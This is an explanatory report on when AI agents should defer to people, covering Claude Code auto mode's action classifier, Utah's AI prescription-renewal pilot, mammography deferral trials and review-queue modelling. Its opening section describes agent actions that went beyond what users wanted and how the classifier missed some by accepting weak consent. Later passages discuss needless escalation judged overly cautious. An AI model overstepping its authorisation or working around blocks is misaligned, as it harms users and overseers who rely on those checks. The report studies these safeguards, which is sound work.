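The classifier applies more than 20 rules for blocking actions, such as deleting data permanently or sending it outside the company. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the particular action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches on a shared server. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

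On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions, the first answer blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second answer reduced that to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second answer raised the share that ran from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. A pharmacy can avoid that problem by recording a pharmacist's approval in a field that code can read, so that no model has to infer it from a message.

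When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user interface, it can't ask for approval, so it ends the process.

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026, after a study in which the mode caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. Auto mode's classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

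The pharmacy could use the same order of tests but leave out the retries. A programming agent that can't delete a branch can often finish its task another way. If a kidney test is missing, the renewal agent has no other safe way to renew metformin. Each new attempt is another chance to get past the checks wrongly, so a single block on a renewal should start the escalation.

### Checking before irreversible steps

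A check can prevent harm only if it runs before the harmful step. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment, the check on whether an action had taken effect ran after the tool call, yet its warning still counted towards the safety rate. If a bonus didn't appear in the ledger after five queries, the agent warned that it couldn't confirm the payment, but by then it had already sent the payment instruction.

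The renewal agent should first do all its reversible work: reading the records, running the checks and drafting the renewal. The checkpoint then inspects the finished draft, and the code sends the draft to the dispensary only after it passes. If the action needs approval, the pharmacist should see exactly what the agent is about to do and approve that specific action.

An agent can take an irreversible step before it reaches the checkpoint. Suppose the prescribing system renews a prescription by closing the old one and opening a new one. If the agent closes the old one first and the checkpoint then blocks the new one, the patient has no valid prescription while the request waits. The system should make both changes together, or open the new prescription before closing the old one.

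The facts can also change while a case waits. If the patient goes into hospital at noon and the pharmacist approves the morning's draft at four, the approval is based on old information. The code should repeat the checks just before sending and return the case if anything has changed. The approval should also specify the drug, dose and quantity, so that the agent can't use it for a different renewal.

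### Choosing the route

Some actions always need a person, however good the evidence is. The pharmacy's list might include:

- renewing an opioid or another controlled drug;
- changing a dose or switching to a different drug;
- renewing a drug for which the service has checked too few past cases to know the agent's error rate;
- deciding any request from a patient who has asked for a person.

Code can enforce most of this list by matching drug codes and comparing the draft with the last prescription. These cases go straight to the pharmacist. For the rest, the agent can first try options that take less work than a pharmacist's review.

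| Route | What it can resolve | Example | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded check | A failed or unconfirmed lookup | Query the laboratory system again | The second query fails or finds nothing new |
| The requester | A detail that the requester knows | Ask which heart tablets the patient means | The reply is unclear or late |
| A stronger model | Complete evidence that is hard to interpret | Reread a complicated hospital letter | Its estimate is still below the threshold |
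| A specialist | Everything else, including missing approvals | Ask the duty pharmacist | The specialist decides or the deadline passes |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend the first two routes and a hand-off to a person. They call the check "bounded" because the agent makes one limited attempt and gains no new powers from it. Without that limit, an agent could keep searching until it found something that looked like permission. Questions to the requester should be specific. For example, "Do you mean bisoprolol or ramipril?" is easier to answer than "Please provide more information".

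The idea of using a stronger model comes from the junior and senior agents in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. The stronger model should come after the requester because it can only reinterpret evidence the pipeline already has. Its proposal has to pass the same checkpoint.

The agent should skip any route that can't resolve the gap. Patients know which tablets they want, but they can't approve their own opioids.

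### What the reviewer receives

A person who takes over a case needs to know what the agent attempted, which condition it couldn't meet and what decision remains. For a metformin request, the escalation record might look like this:

```
case:             R-0412
request:          metformin 500 mg, twice daily, 56 tablets
patient match:    name, date of birth and patient number agree
blocked action:   renew_prescription, Tuesday 09:14
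unmet condition:  kidney test within the past 12 months
reason:           out of date; latest final result is 19 months old
already tried:    09:15 queried laboratory again, nothing newer
                  09:16 asked patient about tests elsewhere
                  09:40 patient replied: none
other facts:      prescription active; no interacting medicine found
                  in list updated 4 days ago
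supply left:      until Friday, according to patient
decision needed:  can this patient have more metformin before a new test?
options:          full renewal / short supply and a test /
                  contact prescriber / refuse
sent to:          duty pharmacist, answer due Tuesday 13:00
if no answer:     second pharmacist at 13:00; do not renew
```

The code fills in the unmet condition and the reason from the typed record it made when it blocked the call, so the pharmacist doesn't depend on the model's summary. Each fact has a source or a date, so the pharmacist can see that the remaining supply is only the patient's estimate. The options include a short supply, which the agent isn't permitted to choose. When the pharmacist decides, the system adds their name, the decision, the time and the reason.

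The reviewer also needs the power to disagree. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law from November 2026 that defines "meaningful review" of clinical AI. Under the draft, a licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or missing information needed to judge the output.

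### If nobody answers

Every escalation also needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds by the deadline. If the system then renews the prescription, it treats silence as approval, most often on the busiest days, when the pharmacist is least likely to have looked at the request. Utah's draft explicitly excludes this arrangement, in which an output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. Refusing the request at the deadline is no better, since the patient then goes without medicine because of a staff shortage. If the request keeps waiting, the patient may run out of tablets before anyone sees it.

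The safest default is to leave the request undecided and keep passing it to the next named person. The deadlines should depend on how long the patient can wait. In the example, the tablets run out on Friday, so the request could go to a second pharmacist at 13:00 on Tuesday and to the pharmacy manager on Wednesday morning. Meanwhile, the patient should get a message that a pharmacist has not yet decided, with a number to call. The log should record the case as unanswered, not as a refusal or a technical failure.

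Unfinished code can usually wait, so Claude Code can end its process when it has nobody to ask, but patients often can't wait for their medicine. If nobody reviews cases at weekends, the service should tell them so when they make the request and direct anyone who can't wait until Monday to a service that is open.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a scheme much like the invented pharmacy. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system from the company Doctronic. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends certain state licensing rules for the pilot and lets the AI renew about 190 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes metformin and two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. The AI may not start a new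 medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

To renew a prescription, the patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label, and the system checks that the names match. It then searches Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and laboratory tests before deciding whether to renew.

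The agreement gives three ways to reach a physician:

- The patient can ask for one at any point.
- The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can send it to a Doctronic physician.
- The system must escalate a case itself if the information conflicts, if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow.

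The escalation section gives no values for its thresholds, so an outsider couldn't use it to tell whether the system should have escalated a particular request. It also sets no deadline for the physician's answer, although the agreement elsewhere promises immediate attention for urgent cases. If the AI can't identify the patient or read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. In the terms used here, the AI has abstained but not deferred, because no clinician receives the case.

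The AI also relies on the patient's account of laboratory tests, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions.

Under the agreement, human review shrinks in stages. Physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the 250 and 1,000 limits to requests in each group of medicines rather than to patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription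 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second stage will sample 10% of cases.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, writing that it had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The state's licensing division and AI office replied the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The pilot continued, and the AI office later set up a joint working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet.

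Results from the first five months cover only the stage in which physicians checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended six or seven renewals for which a physician thought the evidence was insufficient and escalated about nine that it could have approved.

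Doctronic then had a second physician review the disputed recommendations. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, a lenient measure because it counts one approval out of two as agreement. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That could also lead it to recommend more renewals on too little evidence, so the company would need to report both figures after any change.

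According to later data reported by Nonalgorithmic, which cites the radio station KUER, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September. This share isn't directly comparable with the 72%, because a request may fail at the identity or photograph stage before the AI assesses it.

Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review. The November draft law would limit such systems by not counting checks of a sample, or checks made after the output has reached the patient, as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third stages rely on those checks, so under the draft the system could reach them only while it has a special agreement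 with the state.

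## What trials of AI deferral in medicine found

Utah's pilot is small, but researchers have studied deferral on a far larger scale in medical imaging, where a system either gives a result for a scan or leaves the scan to a radiologist. Some of these studies simulated deferral on old records, while others followed patients through working clinics.

Many medical tools still cannot defer. A Belgian radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

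### Referring uncertain mammograms

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used past records to simulate sharing one radiologist's work with an AI. The AI gave each mammogram a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It classed mammograms below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For the rest, the simulation used the radiologist's original decision.

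The test set was 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that contributed no training data to the AI. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared. Each of the three referral rows uses a different pair of thresholds.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans the AI cleared alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
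| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, AI clears the most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, AI clears the least and flags the most | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but in the main setting the combination was better than the radiologist on both. This was possible because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the scans it scored very low or very high. The other two referral rows show the effect of changing the thresholds. A screening service can reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity almost as high as the radiologist's, or it can find more cancers by recalling more healthy women.

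The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, including the wrong ones. The records also contained only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that both radiologists missed could not count against the AI. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

A later version of the system went into use at 12 German sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on this study, called PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The AI tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the remaining 42% unclassified. Radiologists still read every scan. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal, an alert prompted them to look again. The alert appeared only after the first reading, so it couldn't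 influence that reading.

Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI, the alert worked like this:

| Stage | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI marked the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

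Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). But PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their old software for harder scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4).

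It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. The one additional cancer per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases per 1,000 of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous.

PRAIM gives some indication of how often a confident "normal" from the AI is wrong. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had also classed as normal, or about one in 4,300. Chance or the way radiologists chose their scans could explain the difference. But radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag, so they may also have missed cancers in the tagged scans. The lower rate therefore probably understates how often the AI was wrong.

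Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as though nobody had read the tagged scans. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, with recalls 15% lower and detection still 16.7% higher than in the control group. This calculation has the same limitation, because it leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### The randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to ordinary double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the system failed to produce a score, the scan got ordinary double reading.

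The first analysis covered about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 |

About 92% of scans needed only one reader, and the total number of readings was 44.3% lower than in the control group. Treating the 306 unscored scans as low risk would have saved only 306 more readings, at the risk of missing a cancer in a scan the AI had provided no information about.

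It took two more years to learn whether fewer readings led to missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Among the trial's 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, and reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

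The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but it is the best evidence from any of these studies that a deferral rule can save expert time without harming patients. The trial used one reading centre, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. A radiologist read every scan, so the evidence concerns only whether to add a second reader.

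Thresholds that work at one site may need to change at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The system's results did not affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

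### How CoDoC learns whom to trust

Two thresholds on the AI's score leave out how good the clinician is on the cases in between. CoDoC, a system from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, estimates this from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, set out the method:

1. For each past case, collect the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC never needs the image.
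2. Choose the score at which the AI's answer changes from "no disease" to "disease", and decide how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
3. At each score, estimate how often clinicians were right among patients with the disease and among patients without it.
4. Work out whether using the clinician's opinion at that score, instead of the AI's, would improve the weighted total of sensitivity and specificity.
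5. For a new case, defer if the score falls in a range where the clinician's opinion gives the better total.

Suppose the past cases include 1,000 cancers and 100,000 healthy women, and sensitivity and specificity have equal weight. In one range of scores, the AI answers "no cancer", but clinicians found 12 cancers and wrongly recalled 600 healthy women. Deferring in this range adds 12/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points, to sensitivity and subtracts 600/100,000, or 0.6 points, from specificity, so CoDoC defers. In a lower range, clinicians found one cancer and wrongly recalled 1,000 healthy women. Deferring there would add only 0.1 points to sensitivity and subtract 1 point from specificity, so CoDoC accepts the AI's answer.

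When the past data contain few cancers, many different thresholds fit the data equally well, and some will work badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. It did about as well as a plain search for the best thresholds on large datasets, and better on a small American one.

Dvijotham and colleagues used past screening records from 25,856 British women to compare CoDoC with the country's usual practice of double reading, with a third opinion if needed.

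| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Sensitivity is lower here than in Leibig and colleagues' study because the count includes cancers confirmed up to 39 months after the scan, many of which no reader had noticed. CoDoC also reduced the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Its best-known result is a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

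The more useful result for a designer is that CoDoC didn't improve every AI system it was tested with. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays from Bangladesh, where five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had each judged which patients needed a tuberculosis test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, but it sent roughly a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist. It didn't improve the other two systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists.

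To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test set's answers. Even then, it barely improved on the two best systems. This supports Madras and colleagues' argument about weaker reviewers. But the radiologists had only the same X-ray as the AI, whereas a pharmacist can phone the patient, so deferral could still help a pharmacy whose agent reads records better than its pharmacists do.

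All of these results come from historical data. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) acknowledge in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that nobody had used CoDoC in a real clinic. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* has since applied a similar approach to scans of liver scarring, and the approach reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

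### Images that nobody can grade

Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy comes closer to an agent acting alone. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness if doctors don't find it in time. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a device called IDx-DR in primary care offices. It gives a result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. One part of the system checks whether the photographs are good enough, so the device can report that an image is inadequate instead of giving a result based on it.

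*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the trial's results for 900 patients as 87.2% sensitivity, 90.7% specificity and 96.1% gradability, so about 4% of patients had no gradable result. The meaning of the sensitivity and specificity figures for patients depends on how the trial counted that 4%.

The next table shows the effect for 1,000 imaginary patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Both devices are about as accurate as IDx-DR on images they can grade. Device A can't grade 39 patients, 15 of whom have the disease, and Device B can't grade 200, including 50 with the disease. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

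| Treatment of ungradable images | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 87.0% / 90.7% | 87.3% / 90.8% |
| Counted as referrals | 88.0% / 88.0% | 90.5% / 73.8% |
| Counted as "no disease" | 80.5% / 91.0% | 65.5% / 92.5% |

The devices look equally good when ungradable images are excluded, although B fails on a fifth of its patients. Counting those patients as referrals shows that B sends many healthy people to a specialist. This count is right if the patients do see a specialist. If nobody follows them up, the last row is closer to what happens, and B in effect misses a third of disease cases.

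An evaluation of a renewal agent should report the same three counts. The agent's selective risk corresponds to the first row. Patients whom Utah's system sends to technical support belong in one of the other two rows, depending on whether they ever reach a clinician.

### Alerts and suppressed predictions

Clinics have used language models mostly to check clinicians' decisions. The clinician handles every case, and the software determines when to interrupt. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to build one such tool, AI Consult. It reads the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal based on the seriousness of any possible problem it detects. The grading is meant to limit interruptions to cases that need them, because clinicians who see too many medication alerts override most of them.

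*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to CIO Africa's *Easy Clinic's AI Tool Cuts Diagnostic Errors, Featured By OpenAI*. Penda and OpenAI ran the study themselves, and it measured the quality of clinicians' decisions more directly than patients' health.

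A randomised trial followed, with results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to ReachMD, the trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, to work with or without the tool. Michigan Public (2026) describes one visit in which an officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with prompting a referral that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect.

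On average, though, patients did no better with the tool. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real reduction of a fifth in treatment failures. The tool did improve notes and treatment plans, which shows that a pipeline can improve decisions, as judged by reviewers, without a measurable benefit to patients.

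A system could hide its least reliable predictions instead of grading its alerts. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), using records from emergency departments at two American hospitals. One model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, or which would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, estimated whether each prediction was likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, in which case it would be hidden from the clinician.

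Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and used two rules to simulate how they would respond to the AI, so no clinician took part. A simulated clinician changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had. In those cases, the simulated clinician always changed the decision if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and changed it 20% of the time otherwise.

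When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, combining their judgments with an AI that hid its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians alone. That doesn't show that hiding doubtful predictions is better than showing them all. Real clinicians would also notice that some predictions were missing, and Brown and colleagues say that the effect on their trust and decisions needs more research. Clinicians could easily take a blank space to mean that the AI had found nothing wrong. A pipeline should therefore show when it has suppressed a prediction, for the same reason that a missing kidney test must be recorded as missing.

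### What transfers to agents

MASAI's rule for unscored scans would work as a default in the pharmacy. If the agent produces no usable estimate, the request would get the review it would have had without AI. PRAIM's order of events is also worth copying for high-risk drugs. The pharmacist would decide first and see the agent's objection only if the two disagreed. This order matters because AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists.

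The pharmacy could also use CoDoC's method to set its thresholds. It would need past requests, each with the agent's score, a pharmacist's decision made without seeing that score, and the right answer. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred examples are typically enough, but the number of unsafe requests matters more than the total. In one of the American datasets, CoDoC learned from 26 cancers among about 7,000 examinations. If 1% of renewal requests are unsafe, the pharmacy would have to check about 2,600 requests to find 26 unsafe ones.

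The results are harder to transfer. Every German screening examination consists of the same four images, taken before the AI starts. A renewal agent chooses which records to open, so the evidence behind its score depends on its own earlier steps. If it fails to look for a hospital letter, it may be confident because it never saw the evidence against renewal. A threshold tested on complete, standard inputs does not protect against that error.

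Screening also involves one decision with two possible errors, whereas the renewal agent can renew, refuse, query another system or message the patient. Each action has its own drawbacks and can change the information available at the next step. None of these trials tested a system that had to decide repeatedly, during the same case, whether to continue. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes rules for choosing between responses, such as requesting a missing test when the gap is fixable and deferring when uncertainty multiplied by clinical risk exceeds a limit. It is a conceptual framework that has not been tested in a trial.

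There is even less evidence about systems that act without human oversight. Radiologists read every scan in PRAIM and MASAI, and clinicians made every decision in Nairobi. The estimates of what would happen if nobody read the "normal" scans come from recalculation. Only the retinal device gave results without a clinician's interpretation. Its results lead to a referral or a later screening, whereas a prescription renewed by an agent gives the patient a medicine.

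Finally, screening programmes can eventually check whether their decisions were right. Biopsies show whether suspicious cases are cancer, and cancers missed at screening tend to appear within a few years, which allowed them to be counted in MASAI. A pharmacy can't judge a renewal by the patient's later health in the same way, because the patient may have fallen ill anyway or stayed well by luck. If a pharmacist refuses a deferred request, nobody finds out whether renewing it would have been safe. The pharmacy would have to create its own ground truth, for example by having two pharmacists independently judge a random sample of requests the agent renewed, refused and deferred.

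## Over-deferral and the review queue

In the screening trials, a radiologist was available for every scan the AI left undecided. But a renewal service has a limited number of pharmacists, so each needless deferral delays the requests behind it. Checks that each look reasonable on their own can add up to over-deferral.

### How caution accumulates

If an agent works through 20 steps and has an independent 5% chance of stopping needlessly at each one, about 64% of its runs will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.95^20). To cut that to 10%, the designers would have to reduce the chance of a needless stop to about 0.5% per step.

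The renewal agent has fewer steps but the same problem. Its list for metformin has five required facts. If each check wrongly returns "unknown" 5% of the time, about 23% of sound requests go to the pharmacist. Testing each check separately would show only that each works 95% of the time, so the team also needs to measure how often whole requests get through.

The review queue can also fill with safe requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose the agent is about to renew 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and flags 10% of the 990 safe requests, which is 99. The pharmacist receives 108 requests, and only 9 of them, about 8%, are dangerous.

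| Dangerous requests caught | Safe requests flagged | Escalations | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 109 | 9% |
| 90% | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 19 | 48% |

Perfect detection barely changes the pharmacist's day, because nearly all the work comes from safe requests.

Even if 92% of a detector's escalations are false alarms, it may not be deferring too much. If a wrong renewal counts as 100 units of harm and a review as 1, as earlier, the 108 reviews add 108 units and prevent 900. The reviews would prevent more harm than they add even if only one escalation in 50 were dangerous. But this calculation counts every review as 1 unit, which is right only while the pharmacist has time to spare.

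### The pharmacist's queue

Suppose one pharmacist works 7.5 hours a day and averages three minutes per case, for a capacity of 150 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly around their average (with an exponential distribution), and the pharmacist takes cases in order and carries unfinished ones over to the next day. The average time a case spends waiting and under review is then 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals) working days.

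| Arrivals a day | Average cases waiting or under review | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| 135 | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 142 | 18 | 56 minutes |
| 148 | 74 | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 160 | grows by 10 a day | no limit |

The pipeline defers 120 of its 1,000 daily requests, a rate of 12%. Raising the rate to 14.2% nearly quadruples the delay, and at 16% the pharmacist never catches up. A small change to the deferral threshold can therefore overwhelm reviewers, even though it might look harmless in an accuracy test.

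The model underestimates the pharmacy's waits because deferred cases are the awkward ones, and some take far longer than three minutes to review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the wait depends on both the average service time and how much service times vary. Suppose a better case summary lets the pharmacist finish 95% of cases in 1.5 minutes, while the other 5% need a 30-minute exchange with the surgery. The average review time falls slightly, to 2.9 minutes, which would look like an improvement to a service that tracked only that figure. But at 120 arrivals a day, the average wait before review rises from 12 minutes to 29, because everyone behind a long case has to wait for it.

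*SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into agents, concludes that designers must choose an escalation rule and its staffing together. It also requires the expected wait to be shorter than the time in which the action can still be undone. For a prescription renewal, the wait must end before the patient runs out of tablets. In the earlier example, 80% coverage sends 200 cases a day to human review, which is too many for one pharmacist to clear. With two pharmacists sharing a queue, the average wait for review to start would be under three minutes.

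### Changing the threshold as the queue grows

An extra request adds more delay when the queue is already long. At 120 arrivals a day, one more daily request adds about 75 minutes to the total time all requests spend in the system, but at 142 it adds more than 17 working hours. A threshold based on a fixed penalty per review doesn't account for this increase.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system in which cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the AI either decides a case or sends it to reviewers. The AI's reliability also switches at random between a stable state and worse ones, in which the same score means a higher expected loss from error. Losses come from the AI's errors, from each review, and from delay, and the loss from delay grows as the queue lengthens.

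The best policy escalates a case when the expected cost of letting the AI decide is at least the review fee plus the cost of the delay from adding one more case to the queue. So as the queue grows, a case has to be riskier before the system escalates it. When drift makes the AI less reliable, the system escalates less risky cases too, but only if drift raises the cost of errors by at least as much as it raises the cost of congestion, which Wang and Rachev assume.

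In the pharmacy, a busy day might raise the true cost of a review from 1 to 3. The agent would then renew above 0.97 instead of 0.99, and refuse below 0.30 instead of 0.10. That policy may have the lowest total cost, but it gives patients who ask on a busy day worse service than those who ask on a quiet day. The pharmacists should limit how far the thresholds can move, however long the queue is.

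Wang and Rachev show that under such a limit, if the cases people must review for safety arrive faster, on average, than people can review them, either the queue grows forever or the system breaks the limit. Adjusting the threshold can't help then, and the service needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

They also simulated a content moderation service with five reviewers:

| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors |
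|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold reacts to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold reacts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Reacting to drift saved little money but nearly halved the severe errors. The larger gain, from reacting to the queue, is doubtful because the simulation compares a good adaptive rule with a badly chosen fixed threshold. Under that threshold, an average of 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, which implies that the system sent reviewers fewer than 3% of cases. A rough calculation from the paper's parameters suggests that a fixed threshold that sent them the riskiest 38% would cost about 24.

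The model also assumes that reviewers never err, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev leave fatigue to future work. If reviewers make more mistakes as the queue grows, escalation becomes less useful. In a related result, Bartolucci and Vivo find that the busier reviewers are, the riskier an AI output has to be to be worth checking.

### Sharing cases among reviewers

A service with several reviewers can also get more from the hours it has by matching cases to people. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF to do this for fraud analysts. It has three parts:

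1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates, for each case and each analyst, the probability that this analyst would decide it correctly. It learns from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which is the kind of record most companies have.
3. A solver takes a whole batch, such as a day's cases, and finds the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each analyst can take.

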